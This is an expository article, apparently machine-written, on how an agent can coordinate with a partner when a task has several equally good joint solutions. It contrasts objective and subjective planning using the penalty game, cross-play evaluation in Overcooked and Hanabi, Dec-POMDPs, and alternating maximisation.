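# Coordinating with another agent when several joint solutions exist: the objective and the subjective approach

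## The two approaches and a game that separates them

Coordination problems arise when two or more decision makers share a goal, each controls only its own actions, and the result depends on how those actions fit together. Two people moving a sofa through a doorway face this kind of problem, as do two robots in a warehouse. Artificial intelligence researchers study these problems as part of multiagent systems, where an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person. Economists study them in game theory.

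Some tasks can be done together in several equally good ways. When two people carry a sofa, for example, either can take the front end, but they cannot both take it. An agent that controls only itself can plan for such a task in two ways. It can work out the best plan for the pair and carry out its own part, or it can treat the other agent as part of its environment and respond to what it expects that agent to do. The computer scientist Frans Oliehoek calls these the objective and the subjective approach.

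### Policies, rewards and equilibria

In *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek and Amato (2016) describe two robots that clear trash from an office building. One robot can carry a small trash can, but a large one takes both robots. Each robot knows its own battery level but not the other's, detects only what is nearby, and cannot message the other constantly without overloading the office network.

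A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for everything it may have observed so far. One line of a robot's policy might be: after finding a full large can with more than half the battery left, wait beside it. A joint policy contains one policy for each agent, and with two agents each policy is one half of it. The robots also have a shared reward, a single number that both receive at each step and that depends on the state of the building and on what both of them do. The value of a joint policy π is the total reward that the team can expect from following it, which Oliehoek (2018), in *Interactive Learning and Decision Making*, writes in a form equivalent to

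V(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. A joint policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. A joint solution is a joint policy that is optimal or nearly so.

In game theory, a best response is any policy that earns an agent as much as it can get, given what its partner does. A joint policy is an equilibrium if each half is a best response to the other, so that no agent gains by changing its own half alone. With a shared reward, every optimal joint policy is an equilibrium, since a change that helped one agent would help the team and the policy would not have been optimal. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative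 Multiagent Systems*, show this with a game in which two agents each pick one of two actions. They earn x if both pick the first, y if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. If x is larger than y and both are positive, both matching pairs are equilibria, but only the pair worth x is optimal, and an agent that knows the payoffs has a good reason to pick the first action. If x equals y, that reason disappears, and agents that choose at random or by some private bias may well pick different actions.

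### Describing the team, describing one agent

In Oliehoek and Amato's account, the objective perspective describes the whole situation, and its methods look for plans for all agents at once. "Objective" here means "seen from outside" and is unrelated to an objective function, the quantity that an optimiser maximises. The standard model of this kind is the Dec-POMDP, which describes a team whose members each act on their own observations. The subjective perspective takes the viewpoint of one agent, the protagonist, and treats all the others as part of its environment.

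The objective model is sound for a designer who controls every agent. When all agents see the full state of the world at every step, Oliehoek and Amato suggest thinking of a "puppeteer" who selects joint actions. A solver finds the best joint action for every state, and the designer splits the result into one policy per agent. When the agents observe different things, a puppeteer can no longer choose their actions while they run, and the computation becomes much harder, but the designer can still compute all the policies beforehand and install them. If two joint policies are equally good, the designer picks one and installs each agent's part of it, so neither agent has to guess which one the other is following.

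Now suppose that another company built the second robot, or that a person does its job. The designer can solve the same team model and get the same answer, but can install only half of it. The computed value is now a forecast that assumes the partner will play the other half. The model doesn't justify this assumption, because it describes what each agent can do and observe and what the team earns, but not who wrote the partner's policy or how.

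An agent that follows the objective approach therefore solves the task for all the agents, and then assumes that its partner will play the part the solution assigns to it. Oliehoek and Amato's objective perspective covers only the first step. The second becomes necessary when the designer controls one agent rather than the whole team. Objections to that assumption are not objections to the Dec-POMDP as a model of a team.

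In the simplest form of the subjective approach, the protagonist ignores the other agents and treats their influence as noise. Oliehoek and Amato point out that this lowers the value of the best policy available to the protagonist, and that noise with fixed statistics poorly describes agents whose behaviour shifts as their own information changes. More elaborate versions give the protagonist an explicit model of the partner and compute a best response to it. Oliehoek notes that this works only if the protagonist can predict the others' actions accurately enough. Before the first meeting, it may have little to base those predictions on.

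The two approaches are more similar than they look. An agent that computes an optimal joint policy and plays its half acts exactly like a subjective agent that is certain its partner will play the other half, because its own half is a best response to that belief. The practical difference is where the belief comes from. In the objective approach it follows from the computed solution, whereas in the subjective approach the agent has to work out what this particular partner will do.

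### The penalty game

If a task has one joint solution, reading the belief off the solution may be quite reasonable, at least with a competent partner. Claus and Boutilier designed a class of games in which it is not. Two agents choose at the same moment, without communicating, among three actions: a0, a1 and a2. Both then receive the number in the cell where their choices meet. The penalty k, for mixing up a0 and a2, can be any number from zero downwards. One of the values that Claus and Boutilier discuss is k = −100, which gives this table:

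| | Partner plays a0 | Partner plays a1 | Partner plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a0** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Agent plays a1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays a2** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call it the penalty game and count three pure equilibria, in which neither agent randomises. Two are optimal and earn 10 each, one with both agents playing a0 and the other with both playing a2. Both playing a1 earns only 2, but it is also an equilibrium because the team earns 0 if just one agent switches to another action.

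Both a0 and a2 satisfy the instruction "play the optimum", so an agent cannot use it to choose between them. If each agent tosses a coin to decide, they choose different actions half the time, and their expected reward is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45. They would earn 2 if both played a1.

Having several joint solutions is not enough to cause this. If the table had 10 in place of −100, any combination of a0 and a2 would earn 10, and an agent could pick either without considering its partner. Joint solutions are incompatible when the agents lose value by playing halves of different solutions, and in the penalty game they lose 110.

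A subjective agent approaches the table with probabilities. Say it believes that the partner will play a0 with probability p, a2 with probability q and a1 with probability r. Its expected rewards are then

- for a0: 10p − 100q
- for a1: 2r
- for a2: 10q − 100p

An agent with no information might set all three probabilities to one third. It then expects −30 from a0, −30 from a2 and about 0.67 from a1, so it plays a1. A partner that reasons the same way also plays a1, and they earn 2. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier similarly expect that agents may settle on the inferior equilibrium when they have no means of breaking the symmetry and a wrong guess could bring a penalty.

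The formulas also measure how much the agent would have to know before it could do better. Suppose it is sure that the partner will play one of the two optimal actions, a0 or a2, so that r is zero. Playing a1 then earns 0, and a0 beats it only if p is above 10/11, roughly 91%. An agent that is 90% confident that the partner will play a0 should still play a1, since a0 has an expected payoff of 9 − 10 = −1. But if the agent can rule out a2, a0 is better once p exceeds one sixth. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the small probability that the partner plays a2, and very little on how likely a0 is compared with the harmless a1.

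These figures are for a single round. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also describe a longer game in which the first agent decides whether to enter a coordination problem with two equally good solutions or take a safe payoff of 6. Agents that enter and choose at random fail to coordinate half the time and get nothing at that step, which makes the safe payoff tempting. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out that taking it can be a mistake when play continues and the agents can settle on a solution, for instance by learning from each other's past choices. Later high payoffs may then outweigh the early failures. In the penalty game with k = −100, a clash leaves the team 102 worse off than the safe pair would have, and a coordinated round leaves it 8 better off, so it takes thirteen coordinated rounds to make up for one clash if later rewards count in full.

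### An older dispute over beliefs about other players

Game theorists argued over a similar choice in 1982. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, started from the subjective view of probability, on which a probability expresses a person's own degree of belief, and asked how it would change game theory. As the philosopher Isaac Levi explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they held that a player should form probabilities for the other players' moves and then maximise expected utility, and that no principle of rationality prescribes what those probabilities must be. They treated whether the other players are rational as an empirical question. Kadane and Larkey concluded that some of the field's favourite distinctions, such as the one between two players and many, matter less than people had thought, while the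 distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more. One would expect this if a player's choice should depend on evidence about the opponent.

John Harsanyi replied in the same issue of *Management Science* with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He wrote that the solution concepts of game theory try to characterise rational action among players who all expect each other to act rationally. In his view, setting these concepts aside discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect full rationality.

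Harsanyi is right that a player who knows the opponent is rational should not expect an action that is worse than another whatever anyone else does. A theory that permits any belief at all omits this constraint. But in the penalty game, knowing that the partner is rational, and that the partner knows the same in return, rules out none of the three actions, because each is a best response to a partner who plays the same action. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, describes game theory as holding that equilibrium conditions should dictate beliefs, often uniquely, but in this game they do not determine a unique belief.

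Robert Aumann tried to reconcile the two sides. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), he begins by asking why any player should assume that the others will play their parts of an equilibrium, which he finds especially perplexing when there are several. The reasoning looks circular, because player 1 plays his part only if he believes that player 2 will play hers, and she plays hers only if she believes that he will play his. Aumann's answer uses a looser notion, the correlated equilibrium, in which a chance device privately recommends an action to each player, like a traffic light at a crossing, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation while the others follow theirs. He proves that if all players start from the same prior probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff given what it knows, then their play forms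 a correlated equilibrium. Under these conditions, players who maximise against their beliefs, as Kadane and Larkey wanted, still reach a kind of equilibrium.

The theorem does not break the tie in the penalty game. A device that always recommends a0 to both agents is consistent with it, and so is one that always recommends a2, or one that always recommends a1. The theorem also depends heavily on the common prior. Aumann defends that assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but two agents from different makers have not had the same information. He grants that without a common prior, the theory restricts outcomes very little. One agent may be certain that its partner will play a0 while the partner is certain that the agent will play a2. Each plays the best response to its belief and expects 10, but they get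 −100.

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, reach Aumann's result without assuming the common prior. They require that the players, as a group, never let an outside bettor win money from them without risk, and they prove that an outcome meets this standard exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In the penalty game, even the clash between a0 and a2 meets it. For example, a device could recommend the same optimal action to both agents 95% of the time, choosing a0 or a2 with equal chance, and recommend a0 to one agent and a2 to the other the remaining 5%. An agent that follows its recommendation expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and one that switches to a1 expects 0. Both agents therefore do better by following, even though they lose 100 in about one round in twenty.

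## Testing whether joint solutions are incompatible

A designer can find out whether a task has incompatible solutions before choosing between the two approaches. For a small task the test has four steps:

1. List the joint policies whose value is optimal or within a small margin of it.
2. Take any two of them and swap halves, so that the first agent follows one solution and the second agent follows the other.
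3. Compute the value of each crossed pair and subtract it from the value of the matched pairs.
4. Compare the loss with the value of the best safe alternative, a policy that avoids the risk of a clash.

In the penalty game, two agents who each play their half of a different joint solution earn −100 instead of 10. The safe action a1 earns 2 if the partner also plays it and 0 otherwise.

Let M, C and S be the matched, crossed and safe values, and let p be the probability that the partner has picked the same solution. Aiming for a joint solution is better than playing safe if pM + (1 − p)C is greater than S, that is, if p exceeds (S − C)/(M − C). When S is 0, this threshold is 10/11, as in the previous section. If the partner would have joined in the safe action, S is 2 and the threshold rises to 102/110, or about 93%.

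In the harmless version of the game, where 10 replaces −100, C equals M and the loss is zero. If the partner plays a0 or a2, the choice of approach then makes no difference, so the designer can use the one that takes fewer resources.

The margin in the first step matters too. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. A list of optimal joint policies contains nine incompatible solutions, and players who each pick one at random earn about 0.11 on average. A list that includes near-optimal policies also contains the tenth lever, which earns only 0.1 less when both players pick it and which a partner can't confuse with another lever because no other has the same reward.

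### The cross-play matrix

A task of realistic size has too many joint policies to list. Suppose an agent has three actions and receives one of two observations after each step. In a task of only five steps, it must choose an action for each of 31 possible histories, which gives 3³¹ policies, or about 600 trillion, for that agent alone.

Researchers therefore sample solutions by training. They run the same program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the program's chance events. Each run trains a pair of agents together, which is called self-play, and different runs may settle on different solutions. The researchers then score every first agent with every second agent, including agents from other runs. Scoring agents from separate runs together is called cross-play. If V(i, j) is the value when the first agent comes from run i and the second from run j, these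 values form a square matrix. With n runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the averages as

- self-play: SP = (1/n) × the sum of V(i, i) over all runs
- cross-play: XP = 1/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of V(i, j) over all pairs with i different from j

The diagonal of the matrix gives SP, the remaining cells give XP, and SP − XP is the gap.

Suppose ten runs on the penalty game end with five pairs playing a0 and five playing a2. Every diagonal cell holds 10. Of the other 90 cells, 40 pair agents that made the same choice and hold 10, while 50 hold −100. XP is then about −51 and the gap about 61. But no pairing scores −51, so a designer should look at the cells as well as the average. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) found similar clusters in a hint-and-guess game, where agents scored almost as well with other members of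 their cluster as in self-play and close to zero with everyone else.

Small samples are also risky because three or four runs can miss a cluster entirely. Wolski and colleagues trained eight seeds per version of their program for this reason. In one version, three of the eight were noticeably weaker than the rest, and the researchers warn that a few weak seeds can lower the average when every seed plays every other.

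### Where a gap comes from

A gap does not prove that the solutions are incompatible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that training may instead have stopped at a poor policy, or that the agents may have learned good policies that fail in unfamiliar situations.

Gessler and colleagues demonstrate the second with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. The pair earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Yet when they trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents failed with partners from other runs, because they had adapted to particular buttons and could not handle bulbs that they had rarely seen lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with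 the Alices from all ten pairs.

If a crossed pair does badly in the swap test, the designer should also check whether some other half would do well with every partner on the list. Bob can do this by reading odd and even correctly for all the bulbs. In the penalty game, no action does well against both a0 and a2.

Gessler and colleagues then examined Overcooked, a widely used test of coordination in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a simulated kitchen. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that began in situations collected from mixed pairings. The agents in the second group still never trained with one another, so they could not agree on a shared convention.

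| Kitchen layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Two layouts had almost no gap to begin with, so their solutions were nearly interchangeable. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed most of the gap, which means that unfamiliar situations had caused most of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. Their argument is convincing for Forced Coordination but less so for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 remained. They suspect that this layout has two equally viable strategies, so some of the remaining gap may come from real incompatibility.

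The gap also depends on how the agents were trained. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results for the same kind of learning algorithm on the same layouts. In Cramped Room, its agents scored 253 in self-play, close to the 259 above, but 187 in cross-play. That gap is 66, compared with 2 in the earlier results, so the layout alone cannot explain the difference.

A small gap can also mislead. Runs of one program may all arrive at the same convention and score well with each other across the matrix, even though outsiders don't share that convention. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, observed this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints. They tested off-belief learning, a method in which agents interpret past moves as if a fixed random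 policy had made them. Agents trained this way played well with each other but poorly with agents from ordinary self-play.

Researchers therefore distinguish cross-play within one algorithm from cross-play between algorithms, as *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) does in its definitions. Partners from a different algorithm are not always much worse. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) paired agents from several algorithms and found that they scored clearly higher in self-play on most tasks. But on the 10v11 task, agents trained with the VDN algorithm scored 19.9 in self-play and averaged 18.1 with agents from four other algorithms.

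A partner whose maker used the same method but wrote the program independently falls between these two cases. Wolski and colleagues simulated such partners by varying technical details of one training method, other-play, on a cooperative game called Yokai. They trained 22 versions and discarded 11 whose agents played too badly even in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Seeds were a fair substitute for independent implementations in this case, but the study covers only one game and one method, and the same researchers wrote all the versions. Its result doesn't apply to partners trained by a different method. The usual test remains narrow. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still draws its cross-play partners from the same method and network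 design, though it also tests with imitations of human players and with real people.

### Differences that call for a different response

A designer who collects partners for a test also needs to know when two of them count as different, and a difference in behaviour is not enough. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a learner and a teammate must reach the same landmark, A or B, to earn a reward. If a group of teammates all walk to A by very different routes, the best response to each is still to go to A. A learner trained with this group will go to A every time and fail with a teammate that prefers B. A group with less varied routes, but with some members heading for each landmark, teaches the learner more.

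Rahman and colleagues call the differences between two policies superficial if the policies share a best response, allowing for a small tolerance in value. To check this for a set of partners, they find a best response to each partner and score every partner with every response. The scores form a matrix whose diagonal shows how well each partner does with the response made for it. Low values off the diagonal mean that a response made for one partner fails with another, so the learner needs more than one response.

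In the penalty game, a partner that plays a0 half the time and a1 otherwise behaves very differently from one that always plays a0. The agent should still play a0 with both, which earns 5 on average with the first and 10 with the second. A partner that plays a0 in 85% of rounds and a2 in the rest behaves much more like the one that always plays a0, but playing a0 with it earns 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 on average, and the best response is a1. The criterion therefore depends on the payoffs, and no measure of how similarly two partners behave can replace it.

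By the same criterion, the differences between the Alices in the button game are superficial, because all the Alices share a best response, even though the Bobs trained in self-play failed to find it. The landmark example is less clear-cut. Rahman and colleagues expect a learner trained with both kinds of teammate to follow its teammate to either landmark, which is a single policy that suits both. This works because the teammate's first steps reveal its choice before the learner has to commit itself. If following takes no extra time, the two solutions are hardly incompatible for such a learner. In the penalty game, the learner can't follow its teammate because both agents choose at the same moment.

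### Tests beyond the average score

An average over many games can hide rare failures. To find them, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted the unit tests that programmers use to check software on specific awkward inputs. They placed agents in Overcooked situations where people would agree on the right move and recorded how often each agent made it within a time limit. They ran each test 50 times, from several slightly different starting positions.

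Some tests concern unusual states of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter, which the agent should deliver whoever its partner is. Others concern the partner. For example, if both cooks hold the same kind of object and the partner is closer to using it, the agent should put its own down. In the most demanding tests, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent needs memory to notice this and take over the partner's work.

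None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, Knott and colleagues also ran a simple planning program they had written by hand. It scored 86% on the tests of unusual states, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the tests requiring memory. Test scores and average reward often did not change together. When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from situations in recorded human games, test scores rose, but the average reward with 20 unfamiliar partner models stayed level or fell. Training with a mixture of imitated humans and planning programs raised the average reward but left the test scores about the same. An evaluation using only one measure would have missed one of these improvements.

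However, these unit tests are poorly suited to finding incompatible solutions, because Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which the right move was ambiguous, and those are the situations in which two joint solutions compete. In their example, the partner has empty hands, and fetching a dish and fetching an onion can both be correct, depending on how the partner likes to play. The tests are good at finding brittle agents, but an agent could pass all of them and still choose the wrong convention.

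Another option is to test the agent with partners it did not train with, each chosen to leave a particular job undone. *PopGen* (2026) uses partners with fixed roles in a version of Overcooked and counts what the agent does with each. When the partner only plated and served soup, an agent trained in self-play put no onions in the pot, while one trained by the paper's new method added about five per episode. With a partner that only filled the pot, the self-play agent fetched more than 22 dishes per episode but never started the pot or served a soup. Unlike a score of zero, these counts show which step was missing.

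Nekoei and colleagues evaluate held-out partners before using them. Each partner should be able to score highly with at least one other agent, since failing with a partner that no agent can do well with shows little. The partners should also score poorly with one another, which Nekoei and colleagues take as a sign of diverse strategies. The objection from the button game applies to this second requirement, because brittle agents also score poorly with one another. Scoring the partners against each other's best responses, as Rahman and colleagues do, would be a better check.

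A further question is when to measure. An agent may do badly in its first episode and well after some practice with the partner. Nekoei and colleagues combine both in a quantity called adaptation regret, which adds up how far the agent falls short of the best possible score over T episodes:

regret = T × (best possible score) − (total score over the T episodes)

An agent needs a good start or fast improvement to have low regret, but the sum doesn't show which it had. In ten games of Hanabi, for example, where the maximum score is 25, an agent that scores 15 every time has a regret of 100, and so does one that scores 5 in the first five games and 25 in the last five. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also report scores at separate points in time. With their most diverse set of partners, agents trained by off-belief learning and agents trained by simple independent learning started at about the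 same level. The independent learners were ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, but the off-belief learners overtook them later. All the methods needed millions of episodes to adapt well to partners trained with a different algorithm, far more than a person would play. The partners' policies stayed fixed, so the results do not cover partners that also adapt.

### OvercookedV2 and the Hanabi challenge

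The original kitchen measured mostly brittleness, so Gessler and colleagues built a new one, OvercookedV2. Its cooks see only their surroundings, and in the new layouts one cook knows the recipe and the other must find it out. The Grounded Coordination layouts have a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty. In the Test-Time Protocol layouts, the only reliable information is a signal after a correct delivery, so the agents have to work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, the second agent must infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot. The table gives self-play and then cross-play scores for the simpler layout of each type, averaged over ten seeds. An average can be negative because points are deducted during play.

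| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts nearly closed the gap in one of the old kitchens but leave the first two layouts far below zero. Self-play agents had learned private signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and a partner from another run either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play partners, has the smallest gaps but also the lowest self-play scores. In Demo Cook its gap is small because its agents hardly score with anyone, so the cross-play score is a better guide than the gap.

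Varied starts alone tripled the cross-play score in Demo Cook, unlike in the other two. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) evaluates its method on the simple Demo Cook layout and leaves the other layouts to future research. An improvement on this layout could come from agents handling unfamiliar situations better, so the evaluation needs a comparison with training on varied starts.

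Agents trained by the same program are convenient partners, but still not realistic ones. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead test agents by pairing them with imitations of human Hanabi players. They trained these imitations on more than 147,000 games from the website hanab.live, first to copy human moves and then to play better without drifting far from them. Entrants get only 3,079 human games to learn from. They must register in advance, and each registration allows a single run of 1,000 games with the imitations. The organisers keep the imitations on their own server so that nobody can train against them.

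In the two-player game, the stand-ins average 22.8 out of 25 among themselves. When paired with them, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, came closest to that score with 21.0. An agent trained as a best response to a model imitating the released games scored 19.4, and ordinary self-play scored 10.2. DeepSeek-R1, a language model not trained specifically for the game, scored 5.4, or 9.9 when its instructions described the players' conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues tested it on only 100 games, and its scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

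Other-play averaged 13.9 with a median of 19, so at least half of its games went well and a large share of the others must have gone very badly. Hanabi gives a score of zero after three mistakes, so a misread hint can ruin a game that was going well. The average alone would not have shown that other-play was an unreliable partner rather than a mediocre one.

Every game used to build the stand-ins follows the H-group conventions, a set of techniques that players on hanab.live learn and combine. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that these conventions leave room for many styles, and the stand-ins' moves do depend on what their partner has done so far. But someone who learned Hanabi at home may interpret the same hint differently. Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the stand-ins and real people to future work.

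## Planning for both agents and playing one half

In the penalty game, finding the best joint policies is trivial, so the objective approach can go wrong only in its assumption about the partner. In larger tasks, how the agent searches for a joint policy also affects which half it plays.

### The model

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato define it by nine elements and illustrate it with a test problem called Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. At each step, each agent opens a door or listens.

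| Element | What it specifies | In Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| D | the agents | two agents |
| S | the possible states of the world | tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| A | the joint actions, one action per agent | each agent opens left, opens right or listens |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | the tiger stays put if both listen; otherwise its position is redrawn at random |
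| Ω | the joint observations, one per agent | each agent hears the tiger on the left or on the right |
| O | the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | each agent hears correctly 85% of the time if both listen; otherwise the sounds are random |
| R | the shared reward for each state and joint action | −2 if both listen, 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, −100 if they open different doors; if only one opens, 9 for the treasure and −101 for the tiger |
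| h | the horizon, or number of steps | chosen by the designer |
| b₀ | the probability of each starting state | one half each |

An agent does not see the other agent's actions or observations, and it does not see the rewards, since they could reveal the state. An agent can still send a message if one of its actions, such as marking a blackboard, changes what the other observes.

A joint policy π is a pair of halves, (π₁, π₂). When the horizon is finite, at least one optimal joint policy involves no randomising, so a planner can ignore the others. To find the value of a joint policy, the planner works backwards from the last step with the formula

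V(s, ō) = R(s, π(ō)) + Σ Pr(s′, o | s, π(ō)) × V(s′, ōo)

Here s is the current state, ō is the pair of observation histories, and π(ō) is the pair of actions the two halves choose, each from its own history. The sum runs over every next state s′ and joint observation o, and ōo is ō with o added. At the last step, only the reward remains. Averaging V over the starting states, weighted by their probabilities in b₀, gives the value of the whole policy.

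In one joint policy for two steps of Dec-Tiger, both agents listen, and then each opens the door away from the sound it heard. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, for a reward of 20. Both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, for a reward of −50. They open different doors with probability 0.255, for a reward of −100. The expected reward is −12.175 for the second step and −14.175 in total, since listening in the first step gives −2. Listening at both steps would give −4. Most of the loss comes from the cases where the agents open different doors, even though each agent hears correctly 85% of the time.

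Splitting the solution takes no extra work, because a joint policy is already a pair of policies, one for each agent. But the planner has chosen each half to fit the other, so how an agent should interpret its observations depends on its partner's half. Suppose that an agent in Dec-Tiger hears the tiger on the left twice in a row. If its partner listened both times, the probability that the tiger is on the left is about 97%. If the partner opened a door at the second step, the tiger's position was redrawn and the second sound gave no information about it, so the probability is 50%. Oliehoek and Amato point out that an agent in this problem cannot detect such a reset. An agent playing its half of a plan in which both listen would therefore still believe the mistaken 97% if its partner followed another plan and opened a door.

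A planner can treat a shared-reward game as a decision problem for one agent that picks joint actions. According to Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), this gives the correct optimal value but discards the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select.

### How hard the optimum is to find

The number of joint policies grows extremely fast with the horizon. Oliehoek and Amato count 729 for two steps of Dec-Tiger, about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four steps and about 10⁶⁰ for six. If two robots push boxes around a grid, with four actions and five observations each, there are about 2 × 10⁴⁷⁰³ joint policies for six steps.

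Cleverer search helps in many cases but probably not in the worst ones. Finding an optimal joint policy for a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. This means it is at least as hard as any other problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. Unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same, the worst cases take doubly exponential time, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Settling for a policy within a fixed margin of the optimum does not make the problem easier in this sense. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case.

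The problem is hard largely because the information is split between the agents. It remains NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the state exactly, as with robots that each know only their own position. If every agent sees the whole state, standard methods solve the model efficiently, although the model grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Oliehoek concludes that researchers should look for special cases, approximations and heuristics rather than expect optimal solutions in general. But if two designers work separately and use heuristics, they may arrive at different joint policies even when the task has a single optimum, and an agent playing its half of one policy may not work well with an agent playing its half of the other.

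### Alternating maximisation

One widely used heuristic improves one half at a time:

1. Choose any policy for the partner and hold it fixed.
2. Compute the agent's best response.
3. Hold the agent's new policy fixed and compute the partner's best response.
4. Repeat until neither half can be improved alone.

With the partner's policy fixed, the agent faces a single-agent problem. Its hidden state includes both the state of the world and the partner's observation history, because that history determines what the partner does next. Each computation therefore takes the subjective view of the partner, although the planner invented this partner's policy. The procedure must stop because every change raises the shared value and there are finitely many deterministic policies. It stops when neither agent can raise that value by changing only its own policy, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

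In the penalty game with k = −100, it stops almost at once:

| Partner's starting action | Agent's reward for a0, a1, a2 | Agent's best response | Partner's best response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 10, 0, −100 | a0 | a0 | 10 |
| a1 | 0, 2, 0 | a1 | a1 | 2 |
| a2 | −100, 0, 10 | a2 | a2 | 10 |

The search never leaves the action it started from, so each starting action leads to a different equilibrium. A planner could also start by assuming that the partner randomises over its three actions. If every combination of the three probabilities is equally likely, the agent's best response is a1 in about 85% of cases, and in those cases the search ends with the pair worth 2. That share falls to about 52% with a penalty of −25 and to about 5% with no penalty.

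Oliehoek and Amato warn that the stopping point can be arbitrarily bad. In Dec-Tiger, if the first agent opens the left door straight away, the second expects −15 from opening the left door too, −46 from listening and −100 from opening the right door, so it also opens the left. If both do this at every step, neither can gain by changing alone, although they would lose only 2 a step if both listened.

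The usual remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this on tasks with no final step. On Dec-Tiger, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, searches from a single random start averaged −35.47 over 500 runs. Keeping the best of 100 starts raised the average to 13.44, almost equal to the 13.45 that the best competing solvers reached. On a small version of the trash-collecting task, a single start already averaged 30.60, close to the best known value of 31.93.

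You et al. also tried a more informed starting point, the solution to an easier problem in which the agents share all their observations. This scored 13.44 on Dec-Tiger without any restarts, but no more than 26.57 on the trash-collecting task, which is worse than the average score from random starts.

Restarts help a planner find better joint policies, but they don't help it choose between equally good ones. In the penalty game, a planner with enough restarts will discard a1 and return a0 or a2, whichever it finds first. Two planners that do this separately will return different actions half the time, so they would do better with a weaker search that always stops at a1.

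### Self-play has the same weakness

Self-play by reinforcement learning replaces the model with trial and error. In the simplest version that Claus and Boutilier studied, each agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each of its actions earns. After playing a and receiving reward r, it makes the update

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

where the learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. The agents explore at first and then increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Claus and Boutilier ran this 100 times on a game with two actions that paid 10 for a match and nothing otherwise. The agents coordinated quickly, but they settled on each of the two solutions in about half of the runs.

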